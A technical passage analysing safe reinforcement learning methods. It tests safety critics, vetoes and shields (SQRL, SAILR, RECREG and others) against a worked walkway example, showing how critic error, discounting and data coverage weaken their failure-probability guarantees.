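That argument uses assumption 1, and assumption 3 extends it to the new task. Assumption 4 is meant to ensure that the veto always leaves an action, but it is too weak. An action that fails 99% of the time satisfies it, because the action has a non-zero chance of avoiding failure. The proof needs the condition given in the appendix, that in every state the policy sometimes proposes an action that passes.

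Theorem 1 states that every policy the agent uses while learning the new task takes only actions that pass the veto, which is true by construction. The appendix version adds the more important conclusion that each of these policies has a discounted failure probability below τ. However, its proof uses the pre-trained policy's critic, and the agent is now following a different policy, so the one-line argument no longer applies.

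The proof relies on assumption 2 instead. Suppose the new policy's failure probability reached τ. At some step the agent would have to take an action that can lead directly to failure, and by assumption 2 that action would lead to failure with probability above τ. The critic would then score the action above τ and the veto would remove it, which contradicts the agent having taken it.

The last step of the argument leaves out the discount factor. A failure one step ahead adds only γ times its probability to the score. The experiments use τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.7 by default. Suppose the agent can always choose between a safe action and one with a 12% chance of failure, and the pre-trained policy almost always chooses the safe one. All four assumptions can hold here. The risky action's exact score is about 0.7 × 12%, or 8.4%, which is below τ, so the action is allowed. If the new task rewards the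 risky action, the agent can take it at every step. Its discounted failure probability is then 21.9%, more than twice the bound, and it has a 98% chance of failing within 30 steps.

The proof works if the floor in assumption 2 is raised from τ to τ/γ, which is 14.3% here. Every action that can cause an immediate failure then scores above τ, whatever the agent does later. But an agent that always has a passing action would then never fail, so the repaired theorem doesn't cover cases where the agent takes a small, tolerated risk.

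### Two exact critics on the walkway

Without such a floor, the risk depends on whose future behaviour the critic predicts. On the walkway, a hurried step has a 0.4% chance of ending in a fall. Let τ be 1% and γ be 1, so that the scores are plain probabilities.

Suppose the agent practised on a task that rewarded care, and its pre-trained policy always creeps. A critic that is exact for this policy scores hurrying at 0.4% in every cell, because the policy would creep through the remaining cells. If the new task rewards speed, the agent proposes to hurry in every cell, and each proposal passes because 0.4% is below the threshold. The agent's total risk is then 3.9%, almost four times the threshold. The critic's score is correct for the agent's new behaviour only in the tenth cell, where no steps follow.

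Now suppose the critic is exact for the agent's current behaviour, including the veto. Hurrying scores 0.4% in the tenth cell and 0.8% in the ninth, and passes in both. In the eighth it scores 1.2%, so the veto rejects it, while creeping scores 0.8% and passes. The agent therefore creeps across the eighth cell and, because the same scores recur, across every earlier cell. It hurries across only the last two cells, for a total risk of 0.8%.

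Both critics appear in the analysis of Srinivasan and colleagues. The proof of Theorem 1 uses the critic of the pre-trained policy, while a corollary about all the policies in fine-tuning filters each policy with its own exact critic. The implementation uses a third critic, whose training targets are computed with actions from the unfiltered policy, because early in training an overly pessimistic critic would otherwise reject most safe actions. On the walkway, this third critic gives even creeping a score above 1% in the first seven cells, so the veto rejects every action there and the agent falls back on the least risky one.

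| The critic is exact for | Cells where hurrying passes | True risk of a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The pre-trained policy, which always creeps | All ten | 3.9% |
| The current policy with the veto | The last two | 0.8% |
| The current policy without the veto | The last two | 0.8% |

Some later work builds this dependence into its definitions. For example, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines, for each policy, the set of states from which an agent stays safe under that policy.

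A critic is also exact only for a particular environment. Srinivasan and colleagues define the true failure probability using the transition probabilities of the practice environment. In one test, they raised the friction of a robot's feet by 25% between the two phases. A critic that was exact before such a change may be wrong after it, even if the policy stays the same.

### A veto that depends on its own effects

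The second critic in the table has a circular definition, because the veto depends on the critic's scores and the scores depend on what the agent will do under the veto. On the walkway, working backwards from the last cell resolves this, because the agent never returns to an earlier cell.

If the agent can return to the same choice, there may be no critic that is exact for the policy its own veto produces. This happens in the earlier choice between a safe action and one with a 12% chance of failure, with τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, if the policy prefers the risky action whenever the veto allows it. If the veto allows the risky action, the agent keeps repeating it, so its exact score is 21.9% and the veto should reject it. If the veto rejects it, the agent plays safe from then on, so the exact score drops to 8.4% and the veto should allow it. Assumption 1 therefore can't hold in this example under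 this reading. Allowing the risky action about a tenth of the time would balance the two, but the veto can only allow it always or never.

Thananjeyan and colleagues face the same circularity. Their critic learns from episodes in which control switches between the main policy and the recovery policy based on the critic's own scores. They don't prove a bound, but argue informally that the agent avoids dangerous regions if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the critic's score. They also note that the effect of the interventions changes over time, even within an episode, which makes learning hard to analyse.

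In most tasks in their experiments, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the agent couldn't avoid it.

### Fixing the later behaviour in advance

One way to avoid this circularity is to score actions under a policy that doesn't depend on the veto. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train a separate backup policy to minimise the chance of failure, and score each proposed action by the risk of taking it once and then following the backup policy. On the walkway, this is the critic that predicts creeping, so a fixed threshold of 1% would again allow a total risk of 3.9%. They therefore give each step its own threshold and require the thresholds to add up to at most χ. Their Theorem 1 then bounds the total failure probability by χ whatever the main policy proposes, provided that the backup policy's own risk from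 the start is below χ.

The reasoning is that a failing run has a last step at which the agent followed the main policy. The backup policy acted from then on, so the chance of failing after that step is at most the step's threshold, and these chances add up to at most χ. But this sum leaves out runs in which the backup policy acted from the start until the failure. If the backup policy has a 1.9% risk of its own and the thresholds add up to 2%, the total risk can come close to 3.9% with every stated condition met. The backup policy's own risk plus the sum of the thresholds is a bound that holds in general. The problem doesn't arise on the walkway, because creeping never fails.

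Spreading χ = 1% evenly over ten cells gives a threshold of 0.1% per step, so the agent has to creep all the way. Goodall and Belardinelli call an even split overly conservative and suggest subtracting only the immediate risk of each action from the remaining budget. The walkway agent could then hurry across the first two cells, which would leave 0.2%, too little to hurry across a third. They also tested the method in four small environments with known transition probabilities, where they could calculate the critic exactly. The agent met the required safety probability in three. In the fourth, which required 96%, it was safe in 95.1% of episodes, with a margin of 0.9 points.

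In larger problems, an agent has to learn this kind of critic too. *FAITH* (2026) trains one with a backup policy that supplies the least harmful next action, and notes that discounting can make the learned critic differ from the intended best-case critic. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a critic trained on a safety policy's data has few examples of the task actions it must later evaluate, such as dragging a bag along a table.

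*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* fixes the behaviour over shorter stretches. The agent chooses among ready-made routines, such as moving to the next intersection, and the critic predicts whether it will complete the chosen routine safely. The correct prediction doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among routines, so data from any mixture of choices can train the critic. But the prediction covers only the chosen routine. If each routine on the walkway covered one cell, hurrying would again score 0.4% everywhere.

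A shield is a mechanism that can override an agent's choices. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield cannot always keep every agent within a tolerated failure probability without interfering with agents that would have stayed within it anyway. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a safe action and one that always fails, and the tolerated failure probability is 50%. An agent that would choose the failing action in only one room is within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is not. The shield observes only the room the agent has reached. If it blocks the failing action there, it may interfere with an agent that was within the limit. If it allows the action in both rooms, some agents are certain to fail.

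Designers therefore have to choose what to assume about the decisions they can't observe. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes that the agent will make later decisions as safely as possible, and notes that assuming the worst would give stricter guarantees. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead makes the safety level part of the state, so that the agent commits to a level for each state that may follow. The paper proves that any policy that depends only on this enlarged state is safe.

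### The experiments with an approximate critic

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent has to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer route. It fell in about 1% of episodes while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. With SQRL it fell about 5% of the time, and with the same two phases of training but no critic it fell about three times as often. In the third, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, though the agent without a critic became better at the task.

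These results favour using a critic, but they don't confirm the theorem. Under its repaired assumptions the agent would never have fallen, so at least one of those assumptions did not hold. The theorem limits a discounted probability, so rates of 1% and 5% don't confirm it even though they are below the 10% threshold. With γ = 0.7, a certain failure seven steps away has a discounted probability of only 8%, which is also below the threshold, and the quadruped's episodes last 500 steps.

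The threshold influenced the agent's choices. Over several trials of the lava task, the agent consistently took the long way round with τ = 0.05 and crossed between the pits with τ = 0.2. The critic's errors could also make the agent too careful. Srinivasan and colleagues describe its behaviour on the cube task as sometimes overly cautious. They also found that training the critic online increased reward on the quadruped's new task, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic.

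### Whether anyone could check exactness

Measuring a critic's error requires the true failure probabilities, which nobody has without a full model of the environment. A designer can instead estimate the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the equation used to train the critic. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) studies how well this gap indicates the accuracy of learned value functions in general. If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, the estimates are exact. Otherwise, it is a poor guide to their accuracy, because errors in the same direction on both sides largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, the average error in the estimates can be 100 times the average Bellman error. A safety critic with a Bellman error of 0.1 percentage points could therefore be wrong about the risk by up to 10 points.

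When data are missing, even a Bellman error of zero doesn't guarantee that the critic is accurate. Suppose the data contain nothing from the tenth cell of the walkway. A critic can estimate the risk there as 50% or zero and carry that estimate back through the other nine cells. Either way, its Bellman error is zero for every recorded state and action. Fujimoto and colleagues found a similar mismatch on standard benchmarks. A method that minimised the Bellman error directly reached a lower Bellman error than an iterative method, but its estimates were less accurate, even with a million transitions collected by the policy being evaluated.

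The other option is to count failures. For the agent that hurries across the last two cells, measuring its 0.8% risk with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 7,900 walks, about 63 of which end in a fall. That checks the critic's score for one action in one state. The exact score may change after the next policy update, so the count has to start again.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against trying to estimate every transition perfectly, because exploration carries risk and the policy rarely visits some transitions. In most of its test environments, agents with a shield learned from data committed about as many violations as agents with an oracle shield.

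## How much critic error a bound can tolerate

Since no learned critic is exact, a useful theorem has to quantify the risk that a given error adds. Wagener and colleagues prove such a theorem for their method, SAILR, which hands control to a backup policy when an action's advantage is too large. As in Goodall and Belardinelli's method, the critic scores each action assuming that the backup policy acts from then on. The backup policy has to be safe from the starting state, but not from every state.

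### The admissibility condition

Let μ be the backup policy and Q_C(s, μ) the critic's average score for the actions μ takes in state s. The estimated advantage of an action a is Q_C(s, a) − Q_C(s, μ), and μ takes over when this advantage exceeds a limit η.

Wagener and colleagues call the critic σ-admissible if its scores lie between 0 and γ in every state that is not a failure, and if every action in every such state satisfies

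Q_C(s, a) + σ ≥ C(s) + γ · E[Q_C(s′, μ)]

The right-hand side is the Bellman target for the backup policy. An exact critic equals its target, so it satisfies the condition with σ = 0. A learned critic may exceed the target by any amount but fall short of it by at most σ. So σ must be at least as large as the largest shortfall over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried.

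On the walkway, the correct score for hurrying is 0.4% in every cell when creeping is the backup policy and γ = 1. If a critic scores hurrying at 0.1% in one cell and correctly everywhere else, σ is 0.3 percentage points.

If no score is wrong by more than e, the critic is admissible with slack σ = (1 + γ)·e. This slack covers the worst case, in which the action's own score is too low by e and the next state's score, which enters the target with weight γ, is too high by e.

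### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 bounds the discounted failure probability of the shielded policy π′, which is the learner's policy with the backup policy's interventions:

V_C(π′) ≤ Q_C(s₀, μ) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ)

Here s₀ is the starting state. The bound holds whatever the learner proposes, so it covers every stage of training without a KL limit. (The published version also caps σ + η at 2γ, but with γ = 0.99 the bound is vacuous long before that.)

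The proof tracks the critic's estimate for the backup policy, Q_C(s, μ), along a run. It uses the performance difference lemma, a more general form of the identity behind the policy-change term in *Conservative Safety Critics*:

V_C(π′) − Q_C(s₀, μ) = E[C(s) + γ·Q_C(s′, μ) − Q_C(s, μ)] / (1 − γ)

The average is over the states and actions that the shielded policy visits, with later ones discounted. The identity holds for any critic, however inaccurate, because the estimates for successive states cancel over the run, leaving only the starting estimate and the failures.

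Admissibility and the veto limit the expression in square brackets. By admissibility, C(s) + γ·Q_C(s′, μ) is on average at most Q_C(s, a) + σ. Q_C(s, a) exceeds Q_C(s, μ) by at most η on average, because the veto blocks any proposed action with a larger advantage and the backup policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. Each step therefore adds at most σ + η to the risk, over an effective length of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

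The walkway has ten steps and needs no discounting, so by the same argument the added risk is at most 10·(σ + η). With an exact critic and η = 0.4%, hurrying always passes, and the bound is 4%, compared with a true risk of 3.9%.

Counting only the steps before a failure gives a sharper bound, which Wagener and colleagues derive on the way to the theorem:

V_C(π′) ≤ ((1 − γ)·Q_C(s₀, μ) + σ + η) / (1 − γ + σ + η)

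One line of the published derivation has V_C where it should have 1 − V_C, but the result is correct. This version can't exceed 1.

### How small the error has to be

Suppose the designer accepts one percentage point of risk on top of the critic's estimate for the backup policy. With γ = 0.99, σ + η must then be at most 0.0001. Even with η = 0, the worst-case error must be no more than about 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points.

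| Discount factor γ | Largest σ + η for 1% added risk | Largest worst-case error for 1% added risk, with η = 0 | Worst-case error at which the added risk reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |

At γ = 0.99, a worst-case error of 0.01 adds 1.99 to the bound, which makes it vacuous. The sharper version gives about 67%.

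A better proof would not lower these figures, because an agent can fail as often as the sharper bound allows. Suppose the agent has the same two options at every step: the backup policy's action, which never fails, and a risky action whose correct score is 2%. The critic scores both at 1%, so each score is off by one percentage point. The estimated advantage is therefore zero, and the agent may take the risky action every time, even with η = 0. If it does, its discounted failure probability is 67%, equal to the sharper bound, and it is certain to fail eventually.

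In practice η can't be zero either. When scores are off by up to e, an action exactly as safe as the backup policy's can appear 2e riskier, and the veto may block it unless η is at least 2e. Setting η = 2e brings σ + η to almost 4e, which lowers the tolerable error to about 0.000025.

Checking a single score this precisely by counting failures would take about four million episodes for an action with a true risk of 1%.

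A designer who knows the transition probabilities can reduce the slack σ with exact Bellman updates. Each full sweep multiplies σ by γ, provided the backup policy switches to the action with the lowest new score. At γ = 0.99, reducing σ from 0.02 to 0.0001 takes about 530 sweeps. If the probabilities are unknown, the updates introduce errors of their own.

Still, this bound multiplies the error by 1/(1 − γ), whereas the policy-change term in *Conservative Safety Critics* contains the square of that factor. If the critic is exact and η is zero, the additive slack is zero. The expected-cost bound of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is of the same kind, with a small additive slack for a critic accurate to within ε.

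### What SAILR's own experiments used

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. A point robot earns reward for following a circular path that lies partly outside the permitted area, and a running robot called the half-cheetah must keep one of its links within a range of heights. They set η to 0.08 for the point robot's neural critic and to 0.2 for a planning-based backup policy on the half-cheetah. With γ = 0.99, these thresholds add 8 and 20 to the bound, even with no critic error.

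The agents nevertheless broke the constraints orders of magnitude less often than the comparison methods, one of which used a conservative critic. The theorem can't explain this success because its bound is vacuous at these settings.

Wagener and colleagues improved their results by replacing the critic's failure indicator with a cost that rises gradually as the robot approaches the unsafe region and is never below the indicator. This pushes the critic's scores upwards, which admissibility permits. When they went back to the plain indicator for the point robot, only the version with an accurate simulator combined high reward with safe training. They attribute the shortfall of the other two versions, which used a neural critic and a simulator with the wrong mass, to approximation errors that make σ large and the bounds loose.

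### Why underestimates matter more

The admissibility condition is one-sided because only underestimating risk compromises safety: the veto may then allow an action it should have blocked. When the critic overestimates risk, the backup policy takes over unnecessarily, which reduces reward. A uniform overestimate doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because SAILR's veto uses only advantages and the overestimate cancels out of them, but it loosens the bound by raising the starting estimate.

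The exception is the backup policy's own score, because the veto compares every other action against it. In the example with two options, half of the harm came from overestimating the safe action. Such an error appears in σ because an inflated score in one state raises the targets of all actions that lead there. If the critic raises the scores of those actions to match, σ stays small, but the inflated estimate propagates back to the starting state and enters the bound there.

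SAILR trains the learner on a modified task in which an intervention ends the episode with a penalty. Under Theorem 1, the learner's total discounted reward is at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε below the best policy's. P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, and ε is the learner's distance from the optimum on the modified task. With at most 1 unit of reward per step and γ = 0.99, the total can't exceed 100. If P is 5%, the learner could lose up to 10 of that, plus ε.

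The same theorem covers the finished policy running without interventions, but adds ε to the bound on failure. Here ε is how far the policy falls short of the optimum in total reward, which can be as high as 100, so keeping the addition to one percentage point requires a policy within 0.01 of the optimum. The proof also requires that wherever the veto blocks one action, it permits another. On the half-cheetah, a simple rule that checked only the predicted height at the next step prevented all violations during training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because the rule sometimes left no permitted action.

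### A low average can hide a fatal error

Training normally minimises average error, but a critic with a low average error can still be very dangerous. Suppose one cell of the walkway is rotten, so that hurrying across it ends in a fall half the time, while creeping is still safe. The critic scores hurrying at 0.4% in all ten cells. That score is 49.6 percentage points too low in the rotten cell, but the scores for the other nineteen state-action pairs are correct, so the average error is only about 2.5 points.

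With η = 0.4%, hurrying passes in every cell. An agent that always hurries falls with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.996⁹, or about 52%. Adding 990 cells where hurrying is perfectly safe and the critic scores it correctly would cut the average error to 0.025 points but leave the risk at 52%.

In this example σ is 49.6 points, so the ten-step bound is 10 × 50%, or 5, which is vacuous. The identity behind the theorem depends only on the average shortfall over the agent's own visits. Nine steps at 0.4% and one at 50% add up to 53.6%, close to the true risk. An average would therefore be enough if it were taken over the states and actions that the shielded policy visits. The worst case is necessary for a theorem that covers every policy the learner might try, including one that goes directly to where the critic is wrong.

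Recorded data usually weight the cells differently. If the recorded agent hurried on 10% of its visits to each cell, hurrying across the rotten cell makes up 1% of the records and adds only 0.5 points to the average error.

A guarantee about the long-run error rate has the same weakness. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts a safety filter's threshold as it observes errors, and proves that the share of steps with an error settles at or below a chosen rate. A rate of 5% allows one error in twenty steps, which would permit a fall on every second ten-step walk. The method detects errors by comparing learned safety estimates from consecutive steps, and assumes that these errors correlate with changes in true safety.

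### Why a reward-seeking policy finds the errors

Training for reward can draw the agent towards the critic's mistakes, which makes average error less informative than it would be if the agent chose its actions at random. Let η be 0.1%, so that the veto blocks hurrying wherever the critic correctly scores it at 0.4%. If the critic scores hurrying across the rotten cell at 0.05%, that cell is the only place where the agent may hurry. An agent that proposes to hurry one time in ten falls on 5% of its walks. Once it has learned to hurry whenever it can, it falls on 50%, even though the critic and its average error are unchanged.

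The agent may later learn to move slowly there, because a fall also ends its reward, but it learns this by falling. If the risk is smaller, it may never learn to slow down. For example, a reward-maximising agent would keep hurrying if this ended in a fall 2% of the time and saved enough time to make up for the lost reward.

Picking the lowest of several risk scores also tends to select an underestimate. Suppose eight candidate actions each have a true risk of 2%, and the critic independently scores each one at either 1% or 3% with equal probability. The lowest score will be 1% in 99.6% of cases.

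In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) suggest a similar explanation for one of their results with a simulated quadrotor. Their algorithm judges whether a state is safe by the lowest predicted violation among some candidate actions. When it drew eight candidates from the policy instead of one, the quadrotor finished almost twice as far from its target. The quadrotor also broke the constraint in 3 of 500 test episodes instead of none, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

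### The perfect-filter theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger assumption and reaches a stronger conclusion. It considers the largest set of states within which an agent can, with certainty, stay forever without failing. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in this set. A perfect filter replaces each unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

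If such a filter exists and every episode starts in the set, the agent never fails during training, whatever algorithm it uses. The proof is by induction, since each executed action leads to another state in the set. Oh and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal under the filter gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The filter maps the full set of possible actions onto exactly the safe ones, so maximising reward over proposed actions, once filtered, gives the same result as maximising it over safe actions.

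The safety conclusion requires only that the filter never let an unsafe action through, while the reward conclusion also requires that it never block a safe one. Neither conclusion has a counterpart to σ. On the walkway, a 0.4% chance of falling makes hurrying unsafe, so a perfect filter would make the agent creep all the way. If a learned filter lets through one unsafe action in one state, the theorem no longer bounds the risk.

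In experiments by Oh and colleagues, a simulated car had to stay inside a square wall and, in one of two tasks, avoid pillars. A filter based on a learned critic's score allowed fewer violations than either comparison method, and they attributed the remaining ones to approximation error. They chose the filter's threshold by comparing reward and total violations across a range of values, so choosing it also involved violations.

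Their other filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated car safely came to a near standstill. No violations occurred in five runs of each task. This result supports checking actions in an accurate simulator, but not trusting a critic's score alone.

### Turning an error bound into a margin

Li and colleagues show how a known limit on critic error could become a safety margin. Their critic predicts the severity of a violation instead of its probability. A function h(s) is positive when the state s violates the constraint and negative when s is strictly within it. An action's correct score is the highest h the agent will reach if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. Because their environments are deterministic, the agent can stay safe after an action exactly when that action's correct score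 is zero or less.

Their Proposition 3 assumes that the critic is wrong by at most ε_Q for every state and action the algorithm checks. The correct score can then be at most ε_Q above the estimate, so any action with an estimate of −ε_Q or lower is safe. With a threshold of zero, the algorithm can wrongly accept only actions whose correct score lies between 0 and ε_Q.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is absent because the correct score is a maximum over the run, so small errors don't add up from step to step. If every executed action passes with the margin, each one leads to a state from which the agent can still stay safe. But the critic can score the safest action up to ε_Q too high, so a passing action is guaranteed only where the correct score of the safest action is −2ε_Q or lower. Closer to the limit, no action may pass.

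Li and colleagues kept the margin at zero in their experiments. They write that the proposition assumes the error bound without establishing it, and that it is hard to know in general when such a bound holds. Their algorithm uses the critic to guide the policy's training but not to veto actions when the policy runs, so even a correct margin would not guarantee that every executed action is safe. With the default settings, the quadrotor broke the constraint in 11 of 500 test episodes. Raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 reduced this to zero but made control somewhat less precise.

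Discounting can use up a margin even when training is perfect. This is partly why *FAITH* treats a learned "safe" score as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate. In Li and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, the safety discount is 0.999, and each update mixes a little of the current h into the score. Suppose an agent stays one unit inside the limit until an unavoidable violation of 0.1 units. If the violation is 96 or more steps away, the discounted score is negative, so a perfectly trained critic would rate the agent as safe.

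### What held-out data can measure

Designers usually test a learned function on data they kept out of training, which lets them estimate averages. They can compare the critic's scores with the frequency of failures in new episodes. They can also measure how often the agent breaks the constraint after starting in a state the critic rates as safe, which Li and colleagues call the false-safe rate. Li and colleagues report it alongside the share of all states rated as safe, because a critic that rates few states as safe can have a low false-safe rate. These figures apply to the current policy and the tested distribution of starting states. Even after 500 episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence.

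The average Bellman error is also easy to estimate, but it is a poor guide to accuracy, as Fujimoto and colleagues describe. The average shortfall in the identity behind Theorem 2 is more relevant, and a designer can estimate it from fresh runs of the shielded policy. But the critic's successive estimates cancel along each run, leaving the measured discounted failure rate minus the starting estimate, so the calculation gives the same information as counting failures.

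The largest error among the held-out records is only a lower limit on the worst-case error, and no sample gives an upper limit without further assumptions. If hurrying across the rotten cell makes up 1% of the held-out records, a random sample of 100 misses it with probability 37%. If none of 300 randomly drawn state-action pairs has an error above some size, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of pairs drawn the same way have a larger one, but a trained policy may spend much of its time in that 1%.

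In a small environment, a designer could test the critic on every state-action pair. Wagener and colleagues generated 10 million training examples on a regular grid for the point robot's neural critic. With four state dimensions and two action dimensions, that is only about 15 values per dimension. Bounding the error between grid points requires a limit on how quickly the risk can change, and the risk changes abruptly at the edge of a rotten plank.

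## Enough data, from the right places

Any limit on a critic's error has to come from data. The agent needs enough samples, and they must cover the states and actions that the critic will evaluate. If the agent crept on every one of a million recorded walks, the data give a very precise estimate of the risk of creeping but no information about the risk of hurrying, and more walks of the same kind would not add any.

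### How many episodes it takes to measure a failure rate

Suppose a designer wants to know one policy's failure probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent, bounded measurements can stray from its true value, gives

P(|F − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²)

Here p is the true failure probability, F is the share of N independent episodes that ended in failure, and ε is the allowed error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 0.01 gives N = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 episodes.

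That figure holds for any p, including one half, where outcomes vary most. Outcomes vary less when failures are rare, so if the designer already knows that p is at most 2%, Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance, lowers the figure to about 1,700 episodes. But an error of one percentage point is large relative to a tolerance of 2%, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 147,000 episodes.

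The designer also needs new episodes after every policy update. For the estimated failure rates of 100 successive policies all to be within 0.01 of the true rates with 95% confidence, the union bound allows each estimate a 0.05% chance of error. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 41,500 episodes per policy, or 4.1 million in total. If every policy fails 2% of the time, the agent fails about 83,000 times during these measurements. In the theorem of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the error that these episodes are meant to limit appears only as the sampling error ζ.

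### A theorem that states its sample size

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Mestres and colleagues at Caltech, specifies how many episodes each update needs. The method has no veto and instead restricts how the policy changes. Let V(θ) be the failure probability of a policy with parameters θ, minus the tolerance χ, so that the policy is within the tolerance when V is zero or less. Before each update, the agent runs N independent episodes and estimates V and its gradient, which describes how V responds to a small change in each parameter. It then takes the step closest to the one that reward alone would suggest, among steps ξ that satisfy

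α·V + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)·‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

with estimates in place of V and ∇V. The designer chooses α, which controls how quickly the policy may use up its remaining safety margin, and β, which penalises long steps. (Neither is related to the α and β in the critic's training objective earlier.)

Proposition 2 assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, at a rate of at most L, that the step size h is below both 1/α and β/L, and that some step satisfies the constraint at every update. Then, with probability at least 1 − Kω, every policy up to update K satisfies

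V(θ_t) ≤ Π_t · V(θ₀) + (1 − Π_t) · c

c = b_V + ε + (√d · b_G + ε)² / (2α(β − L·h))

For a constant step size, Π_t is (1 − αh)^t. Here d is the number of parameters, and ε is the allowed sampling error. The biases b_V and b_G are the errors that would remain in the estimates of V and of each gradient component even with unlimited data.

The proof shows that each update multiplies the gap between the violation and c by at most 1 − αh. A policy that starts within the tolerance therefore never exceeds it by more than c, and one that starts outside drifts back towards c. For this to hold, the number of episodes per update must satisfy

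N ≥ max{ 2B²·ln(4/ω)/ε², 2d·G²·ln(4d/ω)/ε² }

where B and G are the largest values that one episode can contribute to the estimate of V and to a gradient component. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and ω = 0.001, the first term is about 166,000 episodes. With 100,000 parameters and G = 1, the second is about 40 billion. Most of that comes from allowing every component to be as large as 1. If none could exceed 1/√d, or about 0.003, the second term would be about 396,000.

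More episodes shrink ε but don't reduce the biases, which come from standard techniques such as learned value critics. With 100,000 parameters and the settings Mestres and colleagues use for a drone, a bias of 0.001 in every gradient component adds more than 0.5 to the bound. They say they have no tight limits on these biases.

### What the robots did without it

Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments don't meet the requirement on N. To train a humanoid robot to squat, they ran 4,096 simulated copies for 24 steps each before every update, which is as many steps as in 197 full episodes. At 166,000 full episodes per update, the whole run of about 590 million steps would have covered seven updates instead of roughly 6,000. Over 6,000 updates, ω = 0.001 gives Kω = 6, which makes the guarantee vacuous. Lowering ω enough to restore 95% confidence raises the first term to about 262,000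 episodes.

The humanoid settings would also weaken the bound if data were unlimited in practice but ε stayed at 0.01. They used α = 0.00002, which makes the last term of c at least 2.5 even without bias, and that is vacuous for a failure probability. With h = 0.5, the bound for a policy that starts outside the tolerance still contains 94% of the initial violation after 6,000 updates. (In the experiments they replaced the failure probability with a smoother cost, because the all-or-nothing version tended to stall learning.)

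The robots nevertheless did well. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a real humanoid and a small drone without further training. In simulation, the humanoid broke its constraints far less often than with PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint. On the squatting task it was also safer and earned more reward than with Achiam and colleagues' method, although PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about equally well. The real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The violations during training damaged nothing because they happened in a simulator, but a designer who trains on hardware would risk damage to collect the same data.

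### Counting transitions instead of episodes

An alternative is to count what each action does in each state. These counts describe the environment, so they remain valid when the policy changes. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, calculate how many are enough in a small discrete environment. Their Theorem 1 requires

n = (256/ε²) · |S| · H³ · ln(12(m + 2)·|S|·|A|·H/δ)

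samples of every state-action pair, where H is the episode length, m is the number of constraints and δ is the chance that the guarantee doesn't hold. The resulting policy's reward and costs are then all within ε of their targets. For the walkway, with 12 states (ten cells, the far end and a fallen state), two actions, ten steps, one constraint, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is about 370 billion.

The formula requires so much data because it covers every environment of that size. A designer who knows that only the ten risks of hurrying are uncertain, and that each is at most 1%, needs about 123,000 hurried crossings per cell. That is enough to estimate each risk to within 0.1 percentage points, and so the total risk of any policy to within one percentage point.

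Either way, the agent has to try every action in every state. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues point out that some states may be unreachable without a suitable policy and others may be too unsafe to sample often. They therefore also give an algorithm that learns from the states and actions its own policy visits. Its confidence intervals stay wide where there are few visits.

### Coverage

The concentrability coefficient is a standard measure of coverage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the largest ratio, over all states, actions and time steps, of the policy of interest's visit frequency to the data-collecting policy's. The number of samples sufficient to find a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to this ratio. If the ratio is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the policy that collected the data.

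If the recorded agent hurried on 10% of its visits to each cell, the ratio for a policy that always hurries is 10, but it is infinite if the agent never hurried in the seventh cell. The ratio can also be very large when each action is common in the data. Suppose the tenth cell is icy for the first minute, and only an agent that hurries across all nine earlier cells reaches it before the ice is gone. An agent that hurries at random 10% of the time does this once in a billion walks.

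*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, distinguishes data that cover one policy from data that cover all policies, and describes the second condition as difficult to satisfy. A safety critic that must be accurate about any action the learner proposes needs something close to coverage of all policies. Even that may not be enough, since the tutorial lists a negative result for the case where the data cover all policies and the function class can represent every policy's values. Learning becomes possible in that case if the data come from running a policy.

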